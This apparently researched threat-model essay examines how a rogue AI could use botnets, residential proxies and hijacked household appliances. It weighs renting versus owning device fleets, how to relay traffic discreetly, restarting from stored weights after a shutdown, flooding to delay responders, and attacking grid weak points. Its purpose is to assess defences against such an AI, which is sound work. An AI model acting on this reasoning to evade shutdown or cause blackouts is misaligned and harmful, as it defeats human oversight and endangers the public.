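In January 2026 Google had domains belonging to IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy network, removed, and expected this to cut the number of devices available to the network by millions (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026). IPIDEA had advertised more than 6.1 million addresses updated daily, according to The Hacker News. In one week that month, Google had seen over 550 of the hacking groups it tracks using the network, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (quoted in Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*).

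The customers soon had service again. Google found that when proxy operators lose their own devices, they buy capacity from competitors and resell it. In July, Google, the FBI and others took action against one such competitor, NetNut, which had at least two million devices. Apparently, 316 groups had used it in one week in June. Criminals who lose one supplier can therefore find another, and a rogue AI could too.

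### JDY and its 1,500 routers

A single attacker can manage with far fewer homes than a proxy network, which needs many because it has many customers. *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* (Constantin, 2026) describes JDY, a network of devices from homes and small offices, mostly in the United States. Researchers have linked it to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for gaining lasting access to American power, water and communications systems for possible later sabotage.

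The JDY botnet is used for reconnaissance. When somebody publishes a new flaw in a product, the botnet's routers start searching the internet within hours for organisations that are still vulnerable, and the results help state hackers choose their targets. The botnet grew from 650 devices to more than 1,500 and survived an FBI operation against the larger botnet it had belonged to. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecom company Lumen, reported these findings in June 2026.

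JDY has 1,500 devices, less than a thousandth as many as Kimwolf. A single rented server could send just as many queries, so the routers must offer something else, most likely the appearance of ordinary American households and small businesses. A state that can afford any number of servers still finds these routers worth capturing, which is better evidence of their value than a botnet's size. This suggests that a rogue AI would need only a few thousand devices to search for weaknesses discreetly.

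### The routers destroyed in 2023

Between 25 and 27 October 2023, a very large number of routers belonging to customers of one American internet provider permanently stopped working. They showed a steady red light, and resetting them didn't help, so the provider had to replace them. Black Lotus Labs concluded with high confidence that the damage was deliberate. The attacker had probably damaged the firmware, the built-in software that a router needs to start.

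The first reports put the number of routers destroyed at over 600,000, as does IT Brew (2024). Black Lotus Labs later revised its figure to "hundreds of thousands". Internet scans showed that 49 per cent of the provider's modems had disappeared, but the provider may have disconnected some of them itself to limit the damage. Black Lotus Labs now thinks the attack mainly affected routers made by ActionTec. About 179,000 addresses with ActionTec equipment disappeared from the scans between 27 and 28 October, so the 600,000 figure may be much too high.

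The provider served many rural areas, where people may have lost access to emergency services and patients' records, and farmers may have lost data from their fields during the harvest. Replacing routers also takes longer in remote places. Black Lotus Labs could recall only one earlier attack that destroyed equipment this way, and it preceded a military invasion.

The attacker used Chalubo, common malware that dates back to at least 2018. Over 30 days, Black Lotus Labs saw more than 330,000 addresses worldwide contacting Chalubo's control servers, but only one of about 45 control panels was used in the destruction. Black Lotus Labs doesn't know how the attacker first got into the routers, never recovered the destructive code, and found no link to a government. One IT professional told IT Brew that such attacks are rare because the attacker gains nothing.

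That explains why criminals seldom do it, but a rogue AI might have other reasons to cut people off. Destroying a router would leave the AI unable to use it again to relay traffic or join a flood. An AI that could break into the provider's management systems might cause the same outage without capturing the routers one at a time.

### Renting or owning

Relayed traffic is cheap. TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics* mentions a seller offering more than six million home internet addresses at 30 cents per gigabyte. At that price, a terabyte would cost $300 and could carry over 200 billion tokens of plain text, so an AI could afford to relay even a very large volume of messages. An attack by Aisuru cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, according to Hackread's *Cloudflare Blocks Aisuru Botnet Powered Largest Ever 29.7 Tbps DDoS Attack*.

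A rented relay can also provide access to the network it is on. Some captured devices are inside companies, and Kilmer told KrebsOnSecurity that a customer who knows about one can use it as a foothold in that company's network. The AI wouldn't need to own the device for this either.

Owning a fleet would free the AI from depending on a seller, who might cut it off or pass its records to the police. Some proxy companies check who their customers are, and Bright Data and Oxylabs require video calls, according to Spur. Police also pursue people who buy floods. Cloudflare describes an operation in 21 countries that targeted more than 75,000 users of services that sell floods. But an owner has to run control servers, which investigators look for first.

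A rogue AI could also rent out the fleet as proxies and spend the income on accelerators. At 30 cents per gigabyte, two million devices could match the estimated $33,000 a day from mining Monero if each relayed 55 megabytes a day, about a few minutes of streamed video. The real income would be lower, because resellers take a share and KrebsOnSecurity describes a glut of proxies.

For floods, an owner's main advantage is that it can use every device at once, for as long as it likes. If Aisuru had about two million devices when it set its record, each sent around 16 megabits per second. At that rate, a fleet of ten million could send about 157 Tbps, which is nearly a third of Cloudflare's total capacity and far more than most other companies could withstand. But the networks carrying the traffic might fail first, as some American ones did at much lower volumes.

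Sending such a flood could damage networks that the AI and its devices depend on. It would also reveal the devices, because the victim can record the traffic each one sends. Cloudflare gives internet providers free lists of addresses that have been used in attacks, and more than 800 networks have signed up for them. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would do better to relay a little traffic through a few homes and never use them for attacks.

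Once people have found the AI and are trying to shut it down, it has less to lose by launching traffic floods. Floods might delay a response for hours or days by disrupting the services that investigators and providers use to coordinate. Sellers might also refuse to deal with the AI by then, which would make its own fleet of devices more useful. But staff inside a data centre can disconnect a server by hand, however much traffic comes from outside. A delay would help the AI only if it still had copies elsewhere that people couldn't reach in time.

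## How long infected devices stay infected and what removes them

Whether a rogue AI would still have copies out of people's reach involves two kinds of persistence, and either can occur without the other. Malware persists when it stays on a camera through restarts and attempts to remove it. An AI persists when its weights still exist somewhere, together with a machine that can run them.

Devices can stay infected after a botnet loses its controllers, as happened with Mozi. In late 2023 somebody sent Mozi's infected devices an update that removed the malware, and nobody appears to have run the botnet since. Yet *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still counted about 12,500 infected devices on an average day in 2025. Most of them were still following old orders to report to an address that seems to be offline. If a rogue AI lost every machine that could run it, its fleet would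 likewise stay infected but have no AI to command it.

An AI can also survive without any infected devices. A model with ten trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. If the AI runs on an open-weight model, thousands of people already have legitimate copies, and nobody could delete them all. Responders would instead have to find the running copies, along with any notes and instructions that shaped their behavior.

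Segerie's argument that a self-copying AI needs to survive in only one place is therefore correct, but a large model couldn't survive on a single TV box. The box could store a fragment, and someone would have to gather the other fragments on a suitable machine before the model could run. A hard drive could also store the model, with fewer parts to lose. Infected devices could also relay messages between copies running elsewhere.

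Infected devices would be most useful to a rogue AI for helping it restart after a shutdown. If responders shut down every running copy but missed a stored one, a small program on a forgotten router might help start the stored copy. A cheap rented server could do the same, but someone has to keep paying for it, while a home router may go unexamined for years. In both cases the AI would still need access to accelerators.

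### How long infections last

Mirai existed only in a device's working memory, which empties when the power goes off, so unplugging an infected camera removed it. But the camera was still vulnerable. In laboratory tests reported in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), real devices caught Mirai again within minutes.

Reinfection was much rarer in homes than in the laboratory. Çetin and colleagues also followed customers of a European internet provider who had got rid of Mirai, and only 5 per cent of them were infected again in the next five months. They considered several explanations for the difference and found none of them satisfactory. The laboratory tests alone would exaggerate how fast a fleet of infected devices grows back.

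Botnets also depend on their operators to keep infecting new devices. An infection can sustain itself only if each infected device passes it on to at least one other, on average, before losing it. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (Griffioen and Doerr, 2020) used 7,500 decoy devices to record 300 million infection attempts. It found that Mirai and its variants fell below this rate, and concluded that they would die out if their operators stopped pushing the malware onto new devices.

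This fits the decline of the original outbreak, in which the number of infected devices halved roughly every five weeks in the three months after its peak.

A botnet can also lose a device to a rival. The owner of a TV box might not notice the switch, but the first botnet's operator can no longer use the box. Griffioen and Doerr found that malware authors adopt their competitors' methods over time. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient published the flaw that had let the Kimwolf botnet spread so quickly. Kimwolf's growth then slowed somewhat, but several new botnets copied its methods and began competing for the same devices, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports.

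Mozi is harder to explain, because the number of infected devices held roughly steady through 2025 without anyone working to spread it. Griffioen, who also co-wrote the Mozi study, has thus found that Mirai botnets can't sustain themselves but Mozi apparently can. Their designs may explain the difference. Mirai relied on central servers to load the malware onto new devices, whereas every Mozi device carries a copy to pass on and keeps a list of other infected devices.

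Individual Mozi infections are short, with a median of 10.4 hours and a mean of 48.8 hours as measured by Mohammed and colleagues. For the total to hold steady, about 4,000 to 6,000 infections must begin every day. Many of these are probably reinfections after a restart, which the researchers counted as new because they identified each infection by a number that changes every time.

The result also depends on the method. When the researchers instead measured how long devices kept supplying the malware to others, excluding devices seen only once, the median was 11 days.

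A few devices stay infected far longer than the rest. Mohammed and colleagues collected the lists that devices in the Mozi botnet keep of one another for about four months, and 83 devices remained active the whole time. These made up 0.02 per cent of the network, but 71 per cent of the other devices had listed at least one of them. The researchers think that removing such long-lived devices could seriously damage Mozi's connections. An AI that needed only a few dependable relays could use a similarly small number of long-lived devices, even if its other devices came and went quickly.

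Malware installed before a device is sold lasts longest. The FBI warned in June 2025 that the BADBOX 2.0 botnet included TV boxes and other Android devices that criminals had infected before sale. Other devices were infected by apps during set-up. A factory reset doesn't remove malware that is part of the original software, because the reset restores that software. Few buyers of a cheap, unbranded box can get clean software to install, so the infection usually lasts until they throw the box away.

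Attackers can lose control of a device even when the malware on it is permanent. In December 2024, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had internet providers redirect the traffic of up to 30,000 devices infected with the original BADBOX. The malware stayed on the devices but contacted the agency's servers instead of the criminals'.

### Cleaning up through internet providers

Internet providers are in the best position to clean up infected household devices. Çetin and colleagues sorted the addresses of Mirai-infected devices by type of network, and over 87 per cent of those they could classify belonged to consumer broadband providers. A provider knows which customer is using an address and how to reach that person, while the device's manufacturer usually knows neither.

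The researchers worked with a medium-sized internet provider with several million customers and followed 220 who had a Mirai infection. The provider quarantined some of them. When these customers tried to browse the web, they got a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. Only 41 websites still worked, including webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. Customers could end the quarantine by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, or by asking the provider's staff for help. Otherwise, it ended automatically after 30 days.

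Quarantine removed 92 per cent of infections within 14 days. Among customers who received no warning, 58 to 74 per cent of infections disappeared anyway, probably because Mirai doesn't survive a restart. Quarantine therefore raised the share removed by 18 to 34 percentage points, or about 70 to 80 per cent of the infections that would otherwise have remained. In a randomised trial, emailing customers without quarantining them made no measurable difference compared with telling them nothing.

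It worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. In interviews and messages to the provider, some said they had run antivirus software on their PC, which can't remove malware from a camera.

The provider's main difficulty was finding the infections. It acted on daily reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks infected machines. On a typical day the researchers saw about 150 infected addresses on the provider's network, and Shadowserver reported around a tenth as many. Over several weeks the reports would have included more of them, but the 92 per cent success rate applies only to infections the provider hears about. Mirai was also unusually easy to detect because it constantly searched for new devices to infect. A device that only relayed a little traffic for an AI would be harder to notice.

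Çetin and colleagues doubt that quarantine will become widespread, because providers have little incentive to pay for it. The victims of a traffic flood are usually another provider's customers. The incentive may have grown a little since Aisuru's outgoing floods began to damage the networks they came from.

### What happened after the seizures of March 2026

Police usually target a botnet's command servers, which are far fewer than its devices. They did this with Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, and the U.S. Justice Department did not mention removing malware from any of the infected devices.

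The security company Bitsight had been recording the orders that Aisuru's operators sent to infected devices. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* gives an average of 1,559 attack orders a day in the weeks before the seizures. The orders stopped on 19 March, and Bitsight saw none until 15 April. After that the average was 521 a day, about a third of the earlier level, with repeated interruptions of several days.

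These figures are counts of orders, so they don't measure how many devices Aisuru lost. Bitsight had also lost its connection to the botnet's servers during the silence, so it may have missed some orders. Still, the botnet never regained its former level of activity. By the summer Bitsight no longer saw any attack orders, but at the end of June the operators had started installing new proxy software on TV boxes and similar devices.

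Kimwolf also either survived its takedown or came back. In August, CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* described a new version, found by Unit 42, that had been active since February, a month before the seizures. It no longer depended on ordinary domain names, which a court can order a company to suspend. Nobody knows whether the original developers made it or someone else was exploiting the name. In May, Canadian police had arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa, whom KrebsOnSecurity had named in February, on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. CyberScoop reports that he has since been extradited to the United States.

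Other attackers quickly made up for whatever the four botnets lost. Cloudflare blocked 165 petabytes of attack traffic in April 2026, a peak month, even though Aisuru was silent for the first two weeks. Some of this traffic came from reflection attacks, which don't need a large botnet. But Cloudflare reported in the autumn that new variants of household botnets were still appearing.

Police can sometimes clean the devices too. In early 2024 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed malware called Moobot from hundreds of home and office routers that Russian military intelligence had been using, and temporarily blocked remote access to them. This shut down that network, but attackers still use Moobot. Lake (2026), in *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, describes a server that held the malware's source code and records of current attacks.

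The 2023 Mozi update was a more ambitious clean-up because it used the botnet's own channels to reach infected devices worldwide. Either Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities sent it. Earlier researchers counted about 17,000 infected devices a day in 2022, so the 2025 count of 12,500 is a surprisingly small drop after what many people called a complete takedown. The counting methods differ, though, and Mozi may have collapsed in 2023 and then partly grown back.

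A rogue AI could expect the same sudden losses and partial recovery in its own fleet. Losing its relays for a few weeks might matter a great deal if people were hunting for it at the time. Unlike Kimwolf's alleged operator, the AI couldn't be arrested, and the nearest equivalent would be to shut down the machines it runs on.

### New rules and old devices

Governments have begun to regulate the security of new devices. In August 2017, ten months after the attack on Dyn, US senators introduced a bill to set minimum standards for devices that the federal government buys, as Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* recounts. The law that Congress passed in 2020 also covers only government purchases.

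Britain went further with a law that took effect in April 2024. It bans default passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess, which would have ruled out most of Mirai's list of logins. Manufacturers must also provide a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will supply security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a company can comply by promising a very short one.

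The main requirements of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and supply security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively using, including those in products already on the market. These reports could speed up repairs to existing devices if the manufacturer still exists and supports them.

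In March 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of consumer routers made abroad. Shops can still sell models it has already approved, people can keep the routers they own, and manufacturers can apply for an exemption on security grounds.

The restriction could make new routers scarcer and keep old ones in use for longer, because almost all consumer routers, including those of American brands, are made abroad. Where a router is made also has little to do with whether it still gets updates. Most of the routers in the botnet that JDY once belonged to were Cisco and Netgear models, which were vulnerable because these two American companies no longer supported them.

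None of these rules removes the devices already in people's homes. If household electronics last five to ten years on average, people replace between a fifth and a tenth of them each year. At that rate, counting from December 2027, half of the old devices in Europe would be gone between early 2031 and mid-2034, and nine-tenths between 2038 and 2049. The later dates are probably too pessimistic, because devices become more likely to break as they age. But the estimate also assumes that every replacement is secure.

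The remaining tenth could still be a problem. If the world has 40 million vulnerable devices, a tenth is 4 million, twice the size of the Kimwolf botnet. Botnets need only a small share of the vulnerable devices, so the supply has to shrink a great deal before it limits them.

Mozi gives an idea of how long vulnerable devices stay in use. The newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022 and several are much older, yet in 2025 it was still infecting enough devices to keep its size steady. In September of that year, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old or discontinued equipment. Replacing a router doesn't help much if the old one ends up in use in another country.

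Many infected devices are also in countries the laws don't cover. Mozi's devices, for example, are mainly in China and India. European rules may still help there, since manufacturers often sell the same model worldwide. They will do less about the unofficial TV boxes that made up much of Kimwolf, because these often come from obscure sellers whom regulators struggle to trace.

### Countering an AI that has spread worldwide

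If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, a government might consider much more drastic measures than seizing command servers. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens catastrophe and that extensive collateral damage would be acceptable. The paper does not discuss household devices, but its reasoning can be used to judge how much they would matter.

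The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But one explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of an attack and retaliate.

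The pulse could destroy millions of weak household devices and leave the AI's best hardware working, at least while backup power lasted. Vermeer notes that long cables pick up more of the pulse and that buildings weaken it. Metal walls without windows reduce the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. A TV box on a long cable in an ordinary house would probably be more exposed than an accelerator in a data centre. If the AI restored itself from backups after the pulse, people would have crippled their own power and communications and gained very little.

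The second option is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do this. First, large network companies could withdraw the routing information that the rest of the internet uses to reach them, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Second, the 12 operators of the root servers, nine of them American, could switch off those servers, which are at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Most translations would probably fail after about a day, but an AI that had stored the addresses wouldn't need them. Third, people could disconnect the undersea cables and the places where networks exchange traffic. There are more than a thousand of these exchanges, and more than 600 cables are in use or planned.

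Captured home routers wouldn't help an AI much in getting around a shutdown. Each one reaches the wider internet through its provider, so it can't replace a long-distance connection that the provider has lost. Vermeer worries more about an AI that creates new routes through smaller networks and private links, which would require control of professional equipment.

Infected devices would cause more trouble once an internet shutdown ended. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown only contains the AI, and that people would have to eradicate it by other means, without internet access. Providers meanwhile couldn't send updates to routers or quarantine customers. Malware on a device that nobody restarted would still be there afterwards and could contact any surviving copy of the AI.

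Vermeer's third option is to release other AI tools against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power to keep it from the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options but highly speculative, since a hunter capable of defeating the rogue AI might itself escape human control.

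A hunter searching a large household fleet would have to break into millions of devices of different makes, some behind routers, and might disable many by accident. The Mozi update shows that software can clean household devices on a large scale, but that some infections are likely to remain. However, a hunter could leave most of the fleet for later if it first removed the AI from every machine able to run it. Relying on scattered hardware would also be a weakness for the AI. Vermeer expects the hunter to have whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to "scrounge for resources among disparate devices".

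Accelerators therefore still matter most. Vermeer's paper is about options with global reach, so it leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer says these would probably be better where people can identify specific targets. Infected devices could make those targets harder to identify by relaying the AI's traffic. Investigators would have other ways to find the AI, though, since a data centre's operator can see which customers are using its accelerators.

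Graphics cards in homes and offices are a harder problem. No government knows where they all are, and they would keep running if every large data centre lost power. An AI that could get by with a model small enough for one gaming card would be much harder to eradicate from gaming PCs than from cameras, because each PC could hold a complete working copy.

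## Switching household appliances to disturb the power grid

An electric water heater may have less computing power than a TV box, but it draws about 5 kilowatts, roughly a thousand times as much electricity. Someone who took control of enough water heaters, air conditioners and car chargers might be able to cause a blackout by switching them all at once. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) named this demand manipulation attack MadIoT. The paper makes the strongest published case that household devices could do large-scale physical damage, and engineers have argued about it ever since.

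### How a grid stays in balance

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. Any mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which should be 50 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Most of the current comes from heavy spinning generators, whose speed determines the frequency. They slow down a little when demand jumps, because some of their energy of motion goes into meeting it, and speed up when demand drops.

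The inertia of the spinning generators gives the grid a few seconds to react. Automatic controls then raise the output of power stations that operators keep partly in reserve, and slower reserves bring the frequency back to normal over the following minutes. Solar panels have no spinning mass, so a grid that relies heavily on them has less time to react.

If the reserves aren't enough, relays disconnect blocks of homes and businesses that the operator has chosen in advance, excluding hospitals and similar sites. This is called automatic load shedding. Texan rules require relays to disconnect 5 per cent of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, a total of 15 per cent at 58.9 Hz and a total of 25 per cent at 58.3 Hz. This is meant to keep the generators connected, because they disconnect themselves to avoid damage if the frequency falls too far. Each generator that disconnects worsens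 the shortage, and the whole grid can collapse.

Operators keep enough reserves for the grid to survive the sudden loss of any single component, including its largest power station. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) describes a larger loss in Sweden in April 2023, when a maintenance failure disconnected several generators, including two nuclear reactors. The Nordic grid lost 2,130 megawatts (MW), but it was designed to withstand a loss of 1,450 MW. Its frequency fell to 49.3 Hz within eight seconds before reserves and emergency imports brought it back up. It stayed above 48.8 Hz, the level at which load shedding would have started.

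A grid can also fail while its frequency is nearly normal. An overloaded line may disconnect, and its power then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload too. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, can also rise or fall too far in one area and make the equipment there disconnect.

### The first simulations

Soltan and colleagues used a small model of the western US grid to test how a sudden rise in demand affects frequency. When they raised demand by about 30 per cent, every generator disconnected within ten seconds. That increase would take 90,000 air conditioners drawing one kilowatt each, or 18,000 water heaters.

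These numbers are low because the model grid is tiny. It has nine nodes (points where lines meet) and a total demand of 315 MW, about as much as a medium-sized city. Demand on the real western grid has peaked at more than 160,000 MW. Raising that by 30 per cent would take nearly 50 million air conditioners of the same size, so the 90,000 figure is not an estimate of what an attacker would need in the American West.

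The team's second result came from a much more realistic model, with over 3,000 nodes and data from the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008. A rise in demand of only 1 per cent, or 210 MW, overloaded some lines, and the failures spread until 263 lines had failed and 86 per cent of demand was unmet. About 210,000 air conditioners could cause such a rise, a number that Soltan and colleagues put at 1.5 per cent of Polish households. Raising demand in some places and lowering it in others did similar damage with 80,000 devices.

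The same grid was far sturdier when simulated with data from the summer of 2004. A 1 per cent rise in demand made one line fail, and nobody lost power. A 10 per cent rise cut off 46 per cent of demand. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the lines were closer to their limits in 2008. An attacker's success would therefore depend heavily on how the grid was running at the time.

The researchers acknowledged the study's limits. Their simulation of cascading line failures left out some of the protections that real grids have, so it may show only the worst case. Large air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, so the jump in demand is less sudden. On a hot afternoon most of them are already running, so an attacker can't add demand by switching them on. The captured appliances also all have to be on the same grid, whereas a flood of internet traffic can come from anywhere in the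 world.

Soltan and colleagues also simulated an attack on a grid that was restarting after a blackout. Operators restart a grid in small separate pieces, which have little inertia. As a result, 30,000 to 60,000 air conditioners were enough to interrupt the restart in the nine-node model. But an attacker might no longer control the devices by then, because losing power erases malware like Mirai, and a thermostat can't receive new orders until the household's internet connection is back.

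### Adding the protections that real grids have

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the attacks with the missing protections in place. They first reused the nine-node model and raised demand by 15 per cent. Without load shedding, the generators disconnected and the grid blacked out. With load shedding, the grid cut off 15 per cent of demand, the frequency recovered, and every generator and line stayed in service.

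The study then used a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes, whose operator asked that the grid not be named. Demand was about 82,000 MW, so raising it by 1 per cent required switching on about 822,000 air conditioners. This lowered the frequency from 60 to 59.875 Hz and had no other effect. A 10 per cent rise, which required over eight million air conditioners, triggered the first stage of load shedding, which cut power to 5 per cent of demand.

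When the researchers raised demand by 30 per cent, or about 24 million air conditioners, parts of the grid began to run at different frequencies. The worst-affected part went through all three stages of load shedding, but no generators disconnected. When they lowered demand by 30 per cent instead, a quarter of the generation disconnected, but the rest was enough to keep the grid running.

One of their results is less reassuring than they make it sound. When they raised demand and then lowered it sharply, the frequency settled at 61.7 Hz, just under the 61.8 Hz at which generators disconnect immediately. But their settings also disconnect a generator that stays above 61.6 Hz for 30 seconds, so although the attack caused no immediate failure, the grid could have lost generators soon afterwards.

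Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 1 per cent rise in demand could bring down the Polish grid, because a grid that can safely lose a power station should normally cope with a much smaller rise in demand spread across the whole country. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case it loses two nuclear reactors at once, while 1 per cent of its peak demand was about 700 MW. Huang and colleagues concluded that the Polish model did not meet the usual security standard. Soltan and colleagues' simulation also removed every overloaded line immediately, whereas real lines can carry too much current for a while, sagging as they heat up.

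This reply is convincing for the kind of attack Huang and colleagues tested, in which the extra demand is spread evenly over the grid. But they assume that the protections work, and they acknowledge that some past blackouts began with a wrongly set protective device. What they call controlled load shedding would still be serious. Five per cent of demand on their grid is about 4,000 MW, enough for a million homes or more.

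### A better-informed attacker

Cardenas, who helped write that reply, also co-wrote the main argument against it, *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022). The paper first confirms that evenly spread attacks rarely work. In its model of the New England grid, they caused a blackout in at most a few per cent of the simulated cases. The paper then describes an attacker who knows the grid's layout and current state, and uses the devices only where and when the grid is weakest.

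With 150,000 captured devices of 3 kilowatts each, this attacker could cause blackouts much more reliably, and adding more devices made little difference. Load shedding failed because it cut demand evenly across the grid while the shortage was local. Distant power stations couldn't deliver enough electricity to the affected area, and the voltage there collapsed within seconds. Shekari and colleagues modelled more kinds of protection than Huang's team, so this result didn't come from leaving protections out.

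They used a much smaller grid, with 39 nodes. They report that the 3,850 devices at each node could draw about 0.2 per cent of the grid's total power, which implies a total of around 6,000 MW. Demand on the real New England grid reached about 26,000 MW in June 2025. If the number of devices has to grow in proportion, the attacker would need roughly 650,000. Neither study establishes what an informed attacker could do to a grid of realistic size.

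The informed attacker relies on extra analysis, which a capable AI would presumably be good at. It would also need accurate information. Errors averaging 5 per cent in the published data on generation and consumption made the attack about 26 per cent less effective, so publishing less detail could help operators. Changing the load shedding helped more. The attacks became far less successful when Shekari and colleagues made it start where the voltage was falling fastest. The revised scheme also seemed to cope with ordinary faults, though the researchers want more tests of that.

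| Study | Grid model | Change in demand | Devices needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Western US, 9 nodes | +30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2008 | +1% | 210,000 | 86% of demand loses power |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, summer 2004 | +1% | About 180,000 | One line fails, no outages |
| Huang and colleagues | North American grid, over 5,000 nodes | +1% | 822,000 | No outages |
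| Huang and colleagues | Same | +10% | Over 8 million | 5% of demand loses power |
| Huang and colleagues | Same | +30% | About 24 million | Grid splits into islands, no general blackout |
| Shekari and colleagues | New England, 39 nodes | Concentrated locally | 150,000 (3 kW each) | Frequent blackouts |

Grid operators can also prepare in advance. In a 2019 follow-up paper, Soltan and colleagues looked for ways to run power stations so that no line would overload even if an attacker changed demand by 8 per cent. On the New England model, the better of their two methods raised operating costs by at most 2 per cent.

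### Work since 2025

Recent studies focus more on equipment that companies already control remotely. Myrén and colleagues studied Sweden, where firms called aggregators adjust batteries, heat pumps and chargers on behalf of many owners to help balance the grid. A 2023 forecast put this flexible capacity at 1,747 MW in 2025 and 8,000 MW in 2030.

The study simulated sudden rises in demand as large as three real disturbances, of 1,400, 1,675 and 2,130 MW, and the frequency fell below 49.5 Hz each time. Sweden has 1,747 MW of flexible capacity, which is more than the two smaller rises, so the study concludes that an attack on the national grid could already be feasible. However, the attacker would have to control 80 per cent of that capacity to cause the smallest rise and 96 per cent to cause the next, and the real grid survived all three disturbances.

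Their results also allow a rough estimate of what would start automatic load shedding. They used the nine-node model, scaled to Swedish conditions, and found this relationship:

lowest frequency in Hz = 49.92 − 0.06 × extra demand as a percentage of Swedish generation

Extending the line down to 48.8 Hz gives 18.7 per cent, or about 3,300 MW at recent levels of demand, almost twice the flexible capacity forecast for 2025. The higher demand expected in 2030 raises this to about 4,800 MW, which would be well within the 8,000 MW total. But more than half of that total is due to come from hydrogen plants, while heat pumps and car charging would contribute 1,800 MW between them. On these figures, an attacker would need to control industrial equipment too, although falling inertia could lower the threshold.

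*Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) examines the channel that German grid operators use to send instructions to equipment on customers' premises. An attacker who delayed an instruction for several hours could make the equipment use too much electricity at first and too little later. This disturbed the grid for longer than blocking the instruction did. The attacker only needs to interfere with messages to the appliances, without taking control of the appliances themselves.

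Several grid operators are also improving their defences by introducing large batteries that respond very quickly to changes in frequency. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) includes such batteries in its 36-zone model of Great Britain's grid. It also notes that researchers have still done little to evaluate these attacks on real power systems.

### Whether anyone could capture enough appliances

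All these studies assume the attacker already controls the devices. Soltan and colleagues thought their numbers were achievable because Mirai had captured 600,000 devices, though they added that finding that many in one region would be much harder. Mirai is also a poor guide because hardly any of the devices it captured used much electricity.

The same goes for its successors, which consist mainly of cameras, routers and TV boxes. Two million TV boxes at 5 watts each use 10 MW. If every box could also switch on a 100-watt television, the total would be 210 MW, spread over the whole world. The four botnets that police disrupted in March 2026 had hundreds of thousands of devices in the United States. If there were 500,000 and all of them were one-kilowatt air conditioners, they could change demand by 500 MW. That is less than a fifth of what Texas alone keeps in reserve, and the devices would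 be divided among three separate grids.

The world has many connected appliances, but nobody seems to have a good current count. Shekari and colleagues put the number of smart heating and cooling systems in North America at more than 30 million. Soltan and colleagues used a market estimate of 17.5 million homes with smart thermostats in 2018 and assumed two one-kilowatt air conditioners in each, for a total of 35,000 MW, or about 7 per cent of the United States' winter peak.

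The large grid in Huang's study has about a tenth of North America's peak demand, so it might have three million of these systems. At two kilowatts each, they would add up to 6,000 MW, less than the 8,200 MW used in the 10 per cent attack, which cut off only 5 per cent of demand. Many American homes have central air conditioning that draws three or four kilowatts. If every system drew that much, an attacker would still need most of the thermostats on the grid. If criminals had captured 0.4 per cent of them, about the share of homes in which surveys have found an infection, they would control 12,000 thermostats and, at two kilowatts each, perhaps 24 MW.

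An informed attacker in New England would have an easier but still hard task. Shekari and colleagues estimate that homes on their model grid have two million suitable devices, so 150,000 would be about 7 per cent of them. The attacker would also need some devices in nearly every area, because the grid's weak points move as demand changes. Route Fifty (2019) reported that an official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered such attacks unlikely but thought they could become more likely.

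### The makers' servers

An attacker may be able to control many appliances at once by taking over their maker's servers. A smart thermostat or car charger normally keeps a connection open to these servers so that the owner can adjust it from a phone. Whoever controls the servers can send commands to every device of that brand, including devices that a botnet couldn't reach because they are behind a router. The devices would also be concentrated in the countries where the brand sells well, which solves the attacker's problem of getting enough devices in one region.

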